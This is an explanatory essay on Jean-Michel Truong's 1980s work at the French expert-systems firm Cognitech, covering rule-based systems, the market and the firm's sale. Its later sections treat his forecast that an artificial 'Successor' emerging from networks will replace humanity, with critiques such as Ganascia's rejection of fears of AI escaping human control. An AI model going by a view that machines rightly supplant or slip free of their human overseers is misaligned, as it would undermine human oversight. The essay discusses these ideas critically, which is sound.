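# Jean-Michel Truong's work in the 1980s French expert-systems industry and its bearing on Truong's views of AI

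## Jean-Michel Truong and how expert systems were built

Jean-Michel Truong (born 16 April 1950) is a French novelist and essayist who worked in artificial intelligence in the 1980s, at the French expert-systems company Cognitech. He comes from Wasselonne in Alsace and attended two universities in Strasbourg, according to LibraryThing's user-edited page *Jean-Michel Truong*. His legal surname is Xuân Truong Ngoc, according to Author Wars' *Jean-Michel Truong*. Under the name Truong-Ngoc, he wrote the textbook *Expert systems* (1988) with Alain Bonnet and Jean-Paul Haton. His novel *Le successeur de pierre* (1999) won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French prize for science fiction and fantasy. Truong holds that humanity is a stage in the history of intelligence and that an artificial form of intelligence, which he calls the Successor, will replace humanity. He believes the Successor grows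 out of the machines and networks that people build for their own purposes, without anyone having to intend it.

An expert system is a program that reproduces a specialist's judgement in a narrow field by applying rules obtained from that specialist. In a typical expert system of the 1980s, people wrote the rules by hand in something close to plain language, and anyone who knew the field could read a rule and dispute it. The neural networks now associated with the word AI are instead trained on large collections of examples.

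### Knowledge before reasoning

The approach came from Stanford University, where the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi began work in 1965 on DENDRAL, which *Histoire de l'Intelligence Artificielle* counts as the first expert system. The program worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings. Feigenbaum held that knowledge matters more than general reasoning because a general method applied to a real problem runs into more combinations than any computer can examine, and only a specialist's knowledge can reduce them. DENDRAL seemed to support this view, since adding chemistry improved its results more than refining its logic did. In 1977 Feigenbaum coined the name "knowledge engineering" for questioning experts and turning what they know into rules a machine can apply.

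By the mid-1980s this was close to the official view of the discipline. In *Les systèmes experts*, a Canadian government guide for industry, Letendre (1985) reported that AI researchers had given up, at least for the time being, on a general theory of intelligence built around a single problem-solving algorithm. He gave the example of the chess ending of king and knight against king and rook, which has two million possibilities but can be solved with thirty rules. The example makes the method look somewhat better than it would in oil drilling or medicine, where companies and hospitals hoped to use expert systems, because a chess ending has exact laws and a right answer that anyone with a computer can check, and those fields have neither.

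### The parts of an expert system

Letendre divides an expert system into a knowledge base, an inference engine and a user interface. The knowledge base contains facts about the system's field, which are public and on which specialists agree. It also contains heuristics, which are more valuable. These are rules of good judgement that allow a plausible guess, and they are often personal to one expert, who may seldom talk about them. Letendre's example is that the first player in tic-tac-toe should take the centre. Engineers usually wrote such knowledge as IF-THEN rules, with one or more conditions on the left and a conclusion on the right.

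The inference engine is the general program that applies the rules in the knowledge base to a particular case, and it contains nothing specific to drilling or medicine. The user answers questions and reads the conclusions through the interface. In many systems, the interface could also show the chain of rules behind a conclusion, so a doctor or engineer could identify a questionable step.

Because the inference engine holds no knowledge of the field, a developer can empty the knowledge base and reuse the rest. Letendre calls what remains a skeleton, though the usual English word is shell. A shell is an inference engine and editing tools sold without a knowledge base, so customers can add their own rules. Stanford researchers made an early one, EMYCIN, by removing the rules from the medical system MYCIN, and colleagues then added rules for interpreting lung function tests.

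According to Letendre, an ordinary program spells out each step towards a solution and so always runs in the same way, whereas an expert system uses its knowledge differently from one problem to the next. This slightly overstates the contrast, since an inference engine that receives the same rules and the same answers twice will reach the same conclusion twice. The real difference is that an expert system stores knowledge as separate rules instead of embedding it in a sequence of instructions, so a maintainer can, at least in principle, add or delete a rule without rewriting the others.

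An engine can work through its rules in two directions. Forward chaining runs from facts to conclusions. The engine compares the known facts with the IF part of every rule, picks a rule whose conditions all hold, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts and starts again, until no rule yields anything new. Backward chaining runs from a hypothesis to the facts that would support it. The engine takes a possible conclusion, finds the rules that end in it, and treats their conditions as further hypotheses to settle in the same way. When it reaches a condition that no rule can establish, it asks the user.

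Forward chaining suits tasks in which all the data are available at the start and the program has to assemble an answer, such as configuring a computer from a customer's order. Backward chaining suits diagnosis, where each measurement takes time, because the program needs only the facts that bear on the hypothesis being tested.

### An invented example: the train door

In an invented example, a train door will not close, and the maintenance depot has an expert system with three rules for this problem.

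- Rule 1: IF the door stops before it is fully shut AND nothing blocks the doorway, THEN motor suspected (certainty 0.7).
- Rule 2: IF motor suspected AND the motor draws a high current, THEN replace motor (certainty 0.8).
- Rule 3: IF the motor has run past its rated life, THEN replace motor (certainty 0.5).

With backward chaining, the engine starts from the hypothesis "replace motor" and finds that Rules 2 and 3 lead to it. Rule 2 requires a suspected motor, which Rule 1 can establish, so the technician first has to say whether the door stops short and whether the doorway is clear. The system asks for a current reading and, for Rule 3, the motor's age only after that. If the technician had reported a suitcase in the doorway, Rule 1 would have failed and the current reading would have been unnecessary. Forward chaining reaches the same recommendation, but the technician enters all four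 observations at the start. Rule 1 then produces "motor suspected", which allows Rule 2 to produce "replace motor", and Rule 3 produces the same conclusion from the motor's age.

The numbers work as follows. The technician is sure of the observations, so each counts as 1, and Rule 1 gives "motor suspected" a certainty of 0.7. Rule 2 has one condition at 0.7 and another at 1. The engine takes the lower figure and multiplies it by the certainty of the rule itself:

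0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Rule 3 supports the same conclusion at 0.5, on independent grounds. Simple addition would give 1.06, which is more than complete certainty. The engine instead lets the new support close half of the gap that remains between 0.56 and 1:

0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.56 + 0.22 = 0.78

The order makes no difference, since starting from 0.5 and adding 0.56 of the remaining gap also gives 0.78.

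This arithmetic comes from MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Shortliffe and Buchanan set out the method in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975). Their certainty factors express how strongly an expert thinks a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. They are not frequencies from records, so 0.78 does not mean that 78 out of 100 such doors need a new motor.

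The last step also depends on Rule 3 being independent of the others. If Rule 3 concerned an overheated motor rather than an old one, the high current might well be causing the heat, and the engine would count one symptom twice. The engine doesn't check for this, so the person who writes the rules has to. But the exact figures matter less than one might expect. Buchanan and Shortliffe reported in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984) that when the MYCIN group rounded the factors to a much coarser scale, the recommended treatment seldom changed. Feigenbaum's view that having the right rules matters most would predict this result.

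### The knowledge engineer's work

The knowledge engineer's job was to get the right rules, and it started with choosing a problem. *Histoire de l'Intelligence Artificielle* explains that the problem had to be narrow because developers could keep the number of combinations under control only in a limited field with few ambiguities. Letendre adds that solving it must never require common sense. He recommends fields where equipment and idle time are expensive and experts are scarce. He mentions a drill bit that breaks at an oil well with no expert on site, and a specialist who leaves a firm that cannot find a successor.

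DRILLING ADVISOR fitted this description well. The French oil company Elf Aquitaine ordered it from Teknowledge, an American company, to diagnose drilling problems, recommend remedies and suggest how to prevent the problems from recurring. Letendre writes that an expert's late arrival could easily cost $100,000 a day, and that drilling errors had forced the abandonment of wells worth several million. These figures show why a customer would pay for such a system, but they come from the seller's side. Letendre took the case, like his other success stories, from *The Fifth Generation*, which Feigenbaum, a co-founder of Teknowledge, wrote with Pamela McCorduck.

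Engineers then interviewed the expert. For DRILLING ADVISOR, Teknowledge worked with a specialist from Elf. An expert asked to explain in general terms how he works tends to give the textbook account and leave out the heuristics that make him worth consulting. Engineers therefore preferred to go through particular cases, asking at each point what the expert had noticed, what he made of it and what would have changed his mind.

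They wrote a first set of rules from their notes and took them back to the expert, who usually objected. In the invented depot, the expert might point out that every electric motor draws a surge of current when it starts, so a high reading in the first second means nothing. Rule 2 would then need another condition. The expert would have known about the surge all along but not thought to mention it until he saw a rule that ignored it.

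The engineers then ran the system on past cases and compared its answers with those of specialists. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu and colleagues, 1979) describes one of the more careful tests of this kind, carried out on MYCIN. Eight outside specialists judged treatment recommendations for ten cases of meningitis from MYCIN, Stanford faculty members and other doctors, without knowing which came from the program. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, while the faculty members scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent. This is a strong result for a program with a few hundred rules, though the test covered only ten cases, all within the field MYCIN was designed for, and the program never entered routine clinical use.

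A system that did go into daily use had to change as its field changed. The best known was XCON (Letendre calls it EXCON), which the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to check customers' orders. Digital assembled each machine to order from many modules, and about 20 per cent of its systems had shown problems. From 1980 the program checked each order for missing parts and verified details such as cable lengths and memory capacity. Letendre cites a reported success rate of 99 per cent.

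But Digital kept bringing out new products, and each needed rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that the program had grown to 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was becoming harder. With thousands of rules, one person can no longer foresee which of them a new conclusion will set off, so a maintainer can't count on adding or deleting a rule without having to change others.

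Randall Davis, who had worked on MYCIN, estimated in *Expert Systems: Where Are We? And Where Do We Go from Here?* (1982) that even on the best-understood problems, experienced researchers needed at least five person-years to produce a system that was beginning to be robust. A shell could shorten this, and Letendre expected small, cheap systems for personal computers to spread quickly. He was more cautious about large systems, warning of high investment, few specialists, expensive computers and programming languages that hardly anyone outside the specialty knew.

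### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Most of those person-years went into turning experts' knowledge into rules. Practitioners called the slowness and cost of this work the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and widely saw it as the main limit on expert systems. Faster computers did not relieve it, and neither did shells, which came with an inference engine but an empty knowledge base. The work also took up the time of the experts, whose scarcity had justified the project.

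INTERNIST-I, a program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine, shows how much work an expert system could take. Its builders at the University of Pittsburgh drew heavily on the knowledge of one eminent physician, Jack Myers. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-I, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, put the work on its knowledge base at about fifteen person-years. By then the knowledge base described about 500 diseases and was still incomplete.

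They tested the program on nineteen difficult published cases. It did about as well as the hospital doctors who had treated the patients, but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Its builders concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. The faults they listed included its inability to reason about anatomy or the order of events in time, which fifteen more years of adding disease descriptions would not have fixed.

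### Brittleness

Expert systems also failed abruptly just outside the field their rules covered, a weakness known as brittleness. A human specialist does worse on an unfamiliar case but usually notices that something is odd. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). When a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died well before then, because cholera kills through loss of fluid and the diarrhoea needs treatment at once. MYCIN had rules that connected organisms with drugs, but it did not represent how a patient's condition changes from hour to hour. McCarthy allowed that a physician using the program would know this and look elsewhere for the rest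 of the treatment, so the program was safe only as long as its user supplied the common sense.

The system for the invented train door can fail in the same way. Suppose ice has formed in the track. The door stops short although the doorway is clear, and the motor, which is old, strains and draws a high current. All three rules apply, so the system recommends a new motor with a certainty of 0.78, as before. That figure measures how far the rules support the conclusion, so the lack of a rule about ice does not lower it.

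People in and around the field drew opposite lessons from such failures. Douglas Lenat, a former student of Feigenbaum's, concluded that the programs needed far more knowledge, including everything too obvious for an expert to mention, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down by hand. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that beginners follow rules, while experts mostly recognise a situation from long experience of similar ones. In their view, the rules that a knowledge engineer extracts in an interview are those the expert followed as a beginner and has since stopped using, which would mean that longer interviews would not have helped.

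## Cognitech and its market in documents of the 1980s

Cognitech was one of several dozen French companies that tried to build a business on expert systems in the 1980s. Publishers' biographical notes on Truong describe him as its founder and the company as the first in Europe to specialise in artificial intelligence. Both statements probably rest on Truong's own account, as such notes usually do. *A survey of French developments in knowledge based systems*, by Jean-Claude Rault, covers Cognitech's products and financing at the end of 1987 but does not name Truong, nor does a report on the company's sale in the trade publication Tech Monitor.

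The claim to have been first in Europe is hard to test. Most of the small French firms in the field had started within the previous five years, according to Rault, so any lead Cognitech had was probably short. Framentec in Monaco and ITMI near Grenoble did the same kind of work.

### The company and its backers

These firms started when artificial intelligence was in fashion. In October 1981 the Japanese ministry of trade and industry announced its Fifth Generation project, a national plan for a new kind of computer, and chose the programming language Prolog for it. Prolog came mainly from Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille, and Rault writes that the Japanese choice made many French industrialists aware of it. He adds that most French projects grew out of earlier work, usually government-funded, and that France never had a single flagship project.

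Until the end of 1986, the Ministry of Industry supported the field mainly through an agency, ADI, whose contracts helped small companies start up and turned research prototypes into products. ADI closed in early 1987 after a ministerial reshuffle. The ministry then supported the field through its department SERICS and through ANVAR, a state agency for the commercial use of research. ANVAR lent companies money to grow and helped Cognitech raise its capital.

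Cognitech also had venture capital, and Tech Monitor names the Banque Nationale de Paris, then a state-owned bank, among the investors. The Ministry of Defence and RATP, the Paris public transport operator, were customers. The company therefore received public money through both investment and sales, while government research funds for the field were shrinking and suppliers had to find more of their work in industry.

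### Tools and applications

Cognitech sold tools for building expert systems and also built systems for particular customers. Rault lists nineteen French tools for knowledge engineering, and Cognitech is the only company with two of them, Argone and Cognitif. By June 1988 it had a third, Sagane. This was a wide range for a small firm, which had to maintain, document and sell each tool.

Two of Cognitech's applications were administrative. SYMA, developed with the Ministry of Defence, handled what Rault calls "pension liquidation", the French administrative term for calculating what a retired person is owed. SAOR, developed with an organisation called IGIRS, processed administrative documents. Much of the knowledge in a pension system is already written down in regulations, so an engineer can start from a text and a clerk can check the program's answer against it. That would have spared Cognitech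 some of the slow interviewing that held back other projects, although the program's rules still have to be updated when the regulations change.

RUFUS was closer to the classic expert system. It diagnosed faults in the motors, doors and brakes of trains on the RER, the express network that serves Paris and its suburbs, and recommended repairs, so the invented depot with the faulty door had a real counterpart. Rault lists RUFUS under RATP alone, while an undated Tech Monitor report on the annual expert systems conference at Avignon says that RATP developed it with Cognitech. The two accounts are compatible, because many entries in Rault's list name only the customer. The list may therefore include other work by Cognitech and its competitors without naming them. The Avignon report probably describes the 1988 or 1989 conference, because it mentions an expert system in the cockpit of the Airbus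 A320, which entered airline service in 1988, and still treats Cognitech and Framentec as separate companies.

The same report credits Cognitech with a product for identifying ovarian and other cancers, but gives no test results and names no hospital that used it. Many French medical systems had reached the stage of prototypes for evaluation and a few had recently gone on sale, but Rault thought it too soon to judge their success.

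The best evidence that a Cognitech system did regular work concerns Tracor, which Cognitech had built with Sagane to control a production line for Akylux, a fluted plastic sheet, at Kaysersberg in Alsace. Franck Barnu, a journalist at *Industries et Techniques*, saw Tracor at the Avignon show of June 1988, and his article appears in translation in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Science & Technology Europe* (1988). The system had been in use for six months. Only one expert could run this very complex line at its best, and the factory wanted all its operators to benefit from his knowledge, which is the kind of problem Letendre had recommended to buyers.

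### Prototypes and working systems

Tracor stood out at Avignon because it was in daily use. Barnu counted dozens of industrial systems at the show, including one that diagnosed heat losses in a blast furnace from 800 sensors, but found that very few were finished products. He noted that a working program was still far from one that ran in everyday conditions, particularly in a factory, where several months of tests were often essential.

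He gave figures for one case. Framentec had built a system called Logic for the aircraft maker Aérospatiale, to help engineers use computer codes. The prototype took 18 person-months. Turning it into a working system took another 28 at Framentec and as many again at Aérospatiale:

18 + 28 + 28 = 74 person-months

That is a little over six person-years, slightly above the minimum of five that Randall Davis had estimated in 1982. Development after the prototype took three times as much work as the prototype. The customer supplied half of this later work, which a supplier's quotation might not include. Logic cost several million francs in total, and each of the few systems that Barnu considered operational had cost at least one million.

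These proportions matter when reading Rault's list of French applications, because it includes systems still under development as well as finished ones. An entry for SAOR or SYMA shows that Cognitech had a customer and a project, but not whether clerks relied on the program or for how long. Even for Tracor, the evidence stops at six months, before the factory would have had to rewrite many rules for new products or machinery.

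### How large the market was

In November 1986, the market research firm INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* valued the market for AI software and services in France, Italy, Britain and West Germany at nearly $80 million that year and forecast more than $800 million by 1991. This tenfold increase would require growth of about 58 per cent a year.

INPUT had interviewed 127 users by telephone and contacted 52 vendors. Many of the users could not think of a worthwhile application, considered ordinary computer systems more urgent or believed that the technology was not yet ready for serious use. The firm treated much of this as an image problem that better marketing could correct, and it described the technology as "typically user friendly, resilient, well tested". Its case for growth relied on the investments that governments, computer makers and large manufacturers were already making. It argued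 that either the technology had a serious commercial future or these organisations had "got it wrong and wasted a lot of money". But investment by suppliers and governments reflected what they expected customers to buy, and the customers had just told INPUT why they were waiting. Barnu's findings at Avignon two years later suggest that the doubtful users had judged the state of the technology better than INPUT had.

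A year after INPUT's forecast, in the last quarter of 1987, a questionnaire about expert systems went to 1,000 French companies, and 200 users replied, not counting software houses. Rault reports that 30 per cent of them had developed or were developing expert systems, 20 per cent were investigating the subject and 25 per cent were considering a prototype within six months.

Thirty per cent of the 200 respondents is 60 companies, or 6 per cent of the 1,000 that received the questionnaire. The true share of recipients with projects was probably higher than 6 per cent, because some of the 800 that did not reply may well have had them. It was probably also well below 30 per cent, because companies with projects had more reason to reply. The sample may also have favoured enthusiasts. Rault estimated from conference attendance lists and published papers that perhaps 1,000 French companies took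 a significant interest in expert systems. He does not explain how the organisers chose the 1,000 recipients, but if they used those lists, the survey reached hardly any companies that were not already interested.

More than 80 per cent of the companies with projects came from technologically advanced industries such as electronics, computing, avionics and space. This seems to conflict with Rault's conclusion that a large proportion of the organisations with projects or exploratory studies had no traditional link with computing. Exploratory studies may have reached a wider range of industries than projects did, which could explain the difference.

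Banks and insurers were slower to develop expert systems. A separate survey of financial institutions in the second half of 1987 found that 7 per cent had developed one. This is close to the 6 per cent above, but it excludes institutions still working on their first system and is a share of the institutions surveyed, not of everyone who received a form. Rault's own list nevertheless contains about twenty applications in lending, insurance, investment and financial analysis. That is consistent with the low percentage because France had a great many financial institutions.

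The organisers of the Avignon conference estimated that large French companies and utilities had spent around $50 million on developing expert systems in the previous year, about 7 per cent of the American figure. Tech Monitor took these numbers as a sign of French leadership in Europe. It also cited a survey in which 61 per cent of potential users were undecided about expert systems, 25 per cent considered them useful but limited, and 11 per cent considered them vital. The article attributes the last two figures to existing users, but the three add up to 97 per cent, so they more likely come from a single group of respondents.

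About 80 French companies offered tools for this market, not counting American and other European suppliers that operated in France. If the whole $50 million had gone to them, each would have received on average:

$50 million ÷ 80 = $625,000 a year

The real average must have been lower, because customers spent some of the money on their own staff and some on foreign suppliers. A few large firms such as Bull and Cap Gemini Sogeti will have taken more than an equal share. The rest was hardly enough for dozens of small companies to develop and support rival products.

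Rault warned that the range of French products was "still unstable and fragile" and perhaps too rich for the available market. Several mergers had taken place, and he expected more. Elsewhere in the survey he was optimistic, reporting that most observers agreed the technology had taken off in France. His warning carries more weight because he had an interest in the boom through his employer, EC2, which sold the Avignon proceedings and a monthly newsletter on artificial intelligence. INPUT had pointed to a related weakness in 1986, when it expected far more demand for finished applications and services than for development tools, which only specialists would buy.

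### The textbook

Vendors told INPUT that they needed to educate customers as well as sell to them, and several French specialists wrote books for these customers. The French edition of the textbook associated with Truong, Bonnet's *Systemes-Experts*, came out in Paris in 1986 with a subtitle meaning "towards technical mastery". A library catalogue credits it to Bonnet alone. The English edition, which Prentice Hall published in New York in 1988, adds the names of Haton and Truong-Ngoc and has the subtitle *Principles and Practice*.

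*Expert Systems by A. Bonnet, J.P. Haton, J.M. Truong-Ngoc* (1988), a review in the journal *Robotica*, lists the book at £11.95, a price that students could afford. Co-writing the book connects Truong with the methods of expert systems as well as their business side. The book is a much weaker guide to Truong's private opinions about the future of machines, because a textbook by three people has to present what all three can endorse.

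### The takeover and the end of the boom

Framentec, a subsidiary of the nuclear reactor builder Framatome, bought Cognitech for a reported eight million francs, or about $1.3 million. Tech Monitor's report on the sale is undated. The sale most likely took place in the year and a half after June 1988, because Cognitech was still exhibiting under its own name that month and the two prices imply an exchange rate of about 6.15 francs to the dollar.

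Cognitech had reported poor results for the previous year, and its investors decided on a radical restructuring. Framentec bought the company for eight million francs, which was low relative to the industry's costs. That sum would have paid for at most eight of the operational systems that Barnu described, and for only a few as large as Logic. Cognitech had at least three tools and several named applications, so the low price suggests that the tools brought in little money.

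Framentec was also a direct competitor. Both companies sold fault-diagnosis systems, and Framentec's Maintex was running at some 25 industrial sites, according to Tech Monitor's Avignon report. Rault's list includes six applications from Framentec and two from Cognitech, or three counting RUFUS. This overlap made Framentec unlikely to keep Cognitech as a separate company. Some employees resigned because they believed that the new owner would drop the research into medical and other diagnostic systems for short-term gains, at their expense. They stood to lose their work, and a buyer might reasonably have answered that the research had not paid for itself. Tech Monitor also described the outlook for Cognitech's products and research as bleak.

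The sale was one of the mergers that Rault had expected, and it came as the wider field entered what the *Histoire de l'Intelligence Artificielle* calls a new winter at the end of the 1980s. Some French suppliers survived. When the specialist company Ingenia bought 85 per cent of a smaller firm, Dialexis, Tech Monitor wrote, "Knowledge-based systems are not dead in France", which suggests that the field had a poor reputation by then. The purchase gave Ingenia a staff of 140 and an expected revenue of more than $11 million for 1994.

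The most successful survivor was Ilog. The designers of Le-Lisp, a French version of the programming language Lisp, had founded the company in 1987 to develop the language commercially. According to Tech Monitor, Ilog made just over $1 million on revenues of $15 million in 1994. Together the two companies had revenues of about $26 million, three years after the date by which INPUT had expected a market of $800 million in four countries. According to *Patrick Albert*, Kinnernet Europe's profile of Ilog's chief technical officer, Ilog went on to lead the world market in business rules and optimisation. IBM bought it in 2009. Business rules are a company's policies, such as the conditions for granting a loan, written out like the rules of an expert system. Of Cognitech's known products, the pension system SYMA probably came closest to this kind of work.

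## What Truong later wrote and said about machine intelligence

Truong set out his forecast about ten years after Framentec bought Cognitech, first in the novel *Le successeur de pierre* (1999) and then in the essay *Totalement inhumaine* (2001). An earlier novel, *Reproduction interdite*, dates from the late 1980s, when he still worked in expert systems, but it is about human cloning. In it, owners treat clones as livestock and a supply of organs.

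*Le successeur de pierre* is set in the 2030s, when most people live alone in sealed cells and meet others only through the network. The title plays on *le successeur de Pierre*, Saint Peter's successor, the pope. With a small *p*, *pierre* means stone, which suggests the silicon of computer chips. Gallimard reissued the novel in a paperback science fiction series in 2012. The essay *Totalement inhumaine* is better evidence of what Truong believes, because a novelist can give a character an idea without agreeing with it. Its title means "totally inhuman", and the feminine ending suits *intelligence*, a feminine noun, better than the masculine *homme*.

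### The argument for the Successor

Truong starts from the idea that intelligence and humanity are different things. In Truong's view, human beings carry intelligence at present, but it began before them and can continue after them. Truong can therefore ask what will carry it next, a question that makes no sense to someone who defines intelligence by what people do.

Truong describes the Successor as a new form of life that could replace humanity as the home of consciousness. It would have to maintain and reproduce itself in some way, and it would have to be conscious. A machine could do every human job better than a person and still feel nothing. Cognitech's RUFUS met neither condition, since it only diagnosed faulty train brakes from the symptoms it was given.

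The most distinctive part of Truong's argument is that he expects the Successor to arise in computer networks without a designer, much as eyes and brains arose in biological evolution. People build computers, link them and fill them with software for ordinary reasons. For example, a bank connects its branches to save on clerks, a telephone company lays more cable because banks pay for it, and a programmer copies a routine that already works instead of writing a new one. Useful software spreads, people alter it as they copy it, and versions that nobody wants disappear. Biological evolution also works by copying, variation and selection.

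If Truong is right, the Successor has no inventor, and no government could prevent it by closing a laboratory. His account does not depend on a project going wrong, as many warnings about machine intelligence do. The bank, the telephone company and the programmer each do something sensible, and anyone who wanted to stop the process would have to persuade all of them to give up an advantage, and keep persuading their competitors.

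In the last step, the Successor replaces humanity. This does not require war or hostility. People stopped using horses for transport without disliking them. But the argument does not establish that human beings will die out. Bacteria still flourish after billions of years of more complicated life. If machines became the main carriers of intelligence, human survival would depend on whether the machines competed with people for energy, land and materials, and whether they would do so needs a separate argument.

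It also doesn't follow that anyone should be content with the outcome. In the history of intelligence, the end of humanity looks like a handover. That is some comfort to people who value intelligence for its own sake, wherever it occurs, but not to those who value it for what it does for human beings.

### From hand-written rules to the Successor

Publishers' notes present Truong as the founder of Cognitech, which encourages readers to take the forecast as a practitioner's verdict. It is less clear that Truong presents it that way. Dated statements in which he draws a lesson about the Successor from Cognitech or knowledge engineering are hard to find, as are any comments from him since 2023 on language models. The link between the two halves of his career is therefore mostly an inference by others, though a natural and testable one.

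Anyone who had sold expert systems in the 1980s knew from the knowledge acquisition bottleneck that writing rules by hand was too slow. One could conclude that machine intelligence is a very long way off, because nobody could write down everything that people know, or that it will have to arise without anyone writing that knowledge down.

Truong's argument fits the second conclusion. He expects the Successor to come, and he does not expect anyone to write it. But this doesn't show that he learned the lesson at Cognitech, because others had reached it without selling a single expert system. The British mathematician Alan Turing did so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought that a machine able to pass for a person in written conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage, and that he himself could produce about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty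 people working for fifty years would therefore be just about enough:

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 = 1.095 billion digits

Turing remarked that a faster method seemed desirable. He proposed building a simple machine, like a child's mind, and teaching it.

The expert-systems researchers Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky tried something similar while Cognitech's market was still forming. In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), they compared two sets of rules for diagnosing fifteen soybean diseases. They built one set by questioning a plant pathologist, and a program derived the other from 290 diagnosed cases. On 340 new cases, the learned rules ranked the correct disease first 97.6 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the expert's rules. The field was narrow, and a specialist still had to choose the features describing each plant. Even so, the result shows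 that the bottleneck had a possible remedy well before most French expert-systems companies started.

These cases reveal a gap in Truong's reasoning from Cognitech to the Successor. Somebody may still design an intelligence that nobody writes by hand. Turing planned to teach his machine, and Michalski and Chilausky chose the task, the examples and the test. The bottleneck is a good reason to stop writing rules, but not to expect intelligence to appear without anyone trying to produce it. For that, Truong has to rely on the comparison with evolution, which the experience of the 1980s does little to support. XCON, for example, would have become less useful if Digital's engineers had stopped rewriting its rules.

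Current AI supports half of the second conclusion. Language models produce text by predicting the statistically most likely continuation, which they learn to do from immense quantities of writing, as the French online review La Vie des idées (2026) explains. Nobody interviews a doctor and types in the rules, so the old bottleneck no longer applies. Some human labour has moved elsewhere. The linguist Mathieu Valette argues in Inalco's *Génération ou interprétation* (2024), the programme of a study day in Paris, that generative AI still depends on a decisive stage of preparing the input data. Companies also train these models at great expense, with the stated aim of making them more capable. This history fits Truong's claim that nobody has to write the Successor by hand better than his claim that it needs no author. He might answer that the companies are only pursuing their own ends, as the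 bank and the telephone company did. But a laboratory that sets out to build a general intelligence is much closer to being a designer than either of them.

### Others with related experience

Jean Rohmer created and led the AI activities of the computer maker Bull, first in research and then in commercial work. According to his biographical note in the Inalco programme, his teams built some of the largest expert systems in the world. He also helped start Datalog, a field that applies logic to databases, and later developed Ideliance, a program used in military intelligence.

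In his abstract for the study day, Rohmer describes something that looks much like Truong's network. Ever-finer computer circuits and transatlantic cables together form one material that extends from the atom to the planet. He calls it a digital sponge, ready to soak up everything people say and write. For Rohmer, deep learning raises the question of what juice comes out when someone squeezes the sponge.

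He leaves that question open. He also asks whether the programmer's creations can themselves create, and whether programming languages, some of which he considers masterpieces, can represent the works of a culture. He still places the programmer at the centre, inventing languages to narrow the gap between meaning and silicon. Rohmer has continued to develop Ideliance as a tool for what he calls "literary calculation". He spent years working with rules and sees much the same planetary machine as Truong, but has not concluded that it will replace its builders.

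Jean-Paul Haton, Truong's co-author on the textbook, worked mainly on speech recognition. In the 1980s that field was replacing rules written by phoneticians with statistical models fitted to recordings, so he saw data displace rules earlier than most. Any forecast of his own about machine intelligence is not a prominent part of his work. But he has written about Jacques Pitrat, a colleague who went further and devoted his career to programs that could improve themselves. Prade and Haton (2022), in *L’œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, describe Pitrat as the first French AI researcher, active from the early 1960s.

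Pitrat's method relied on metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge. An ordinary rule might link a high current to a faulty motor, while metaknowledge might cover when to try that rule or how to tell that it is wrong. A program that can apply metaknowledge to its own rules can improve them, and if it can also apply metaknowledge to its metaknowledge, it can get better at improving them. Pitrat thought AI was too difficult for human researchers to complete unaided, and he wanted programs to take over more and more of the research.

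In this third and rather elegant response to the bottleneck, people write the first rules by hand and the machine does the rest. Like Truong, Pitrat expected machines to outgrow their authors, but he expected this to happen through a deliberate programme of research. Haton wrote a historical account of this work with Prade, but that does not commit him to Pitrat's hopes for it. Pitrat was still pursuing the idea decades after he began, which suggests how hard it is for people to write the first stage.

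The Belgian anthropologist and economist Paul Jorion comes closest to Truong's forecast. *Paul Jorion*, a publisher's note from Éditions Textuel, also describes him as an AI researcher and developer and as president of an AI start-up. In the late 1980s he worked at British Telecom on ANELLA ("associative network with emergent logical and learning abilities"), a program meant to learn, at a time when Cognitech was selling systems that used rules people entered.

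Jorion holds that the singularity has already arrived, according to *L’intelligence artificielle, déjà plus intelligente que l’humain* (2024), an article in the Belgian news magazine Le Vif. The singularity here is the point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible and changes civilisation in unpredictable ways. Jorion's claim is about the pace of change and who controls it, while Truong's is about what will carry intelligence and consciousness in future. People might lose control of a technology that never becomes conscious, so even if Jorion is right, the Successor need not have arrived.

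### Continuity and novelty

French writers have long criticised forecasts of this kind. A 2018 review article in La Vie des idées cites *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017), in which the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia rejects the fear of an AI that escapes human control. Ganascia argues, in part, that machines do not choose their own goals, however well they learn. This argument has limited force against Truong's view, because the process Truong describes can run without any one machine having goals, much as evolution produced brains without having that as a goal.

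The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, in *Demain les posthumains* (2009), sees transhumanism, the movement to transcend human limits by technology, as a return of gnostic dualism, the ancient belief that spirit is trapped in matter and has to escape from it. This is a more awkward problem for Truong, because his first step, which separates intelligence from the beings that carry it, is open to the same charge. Jean-François Lyotard had already presented both sides of this dispute in *L'Inhumain* (1988), in an essay that asks whether thought could survive the death of the sun by continuing without a human body. One of its two speakers wants to make that possible. The other replies that human thought depends on having a body, with its perceptions, desires and sex, and that a machine without these would not be continuing human thought.

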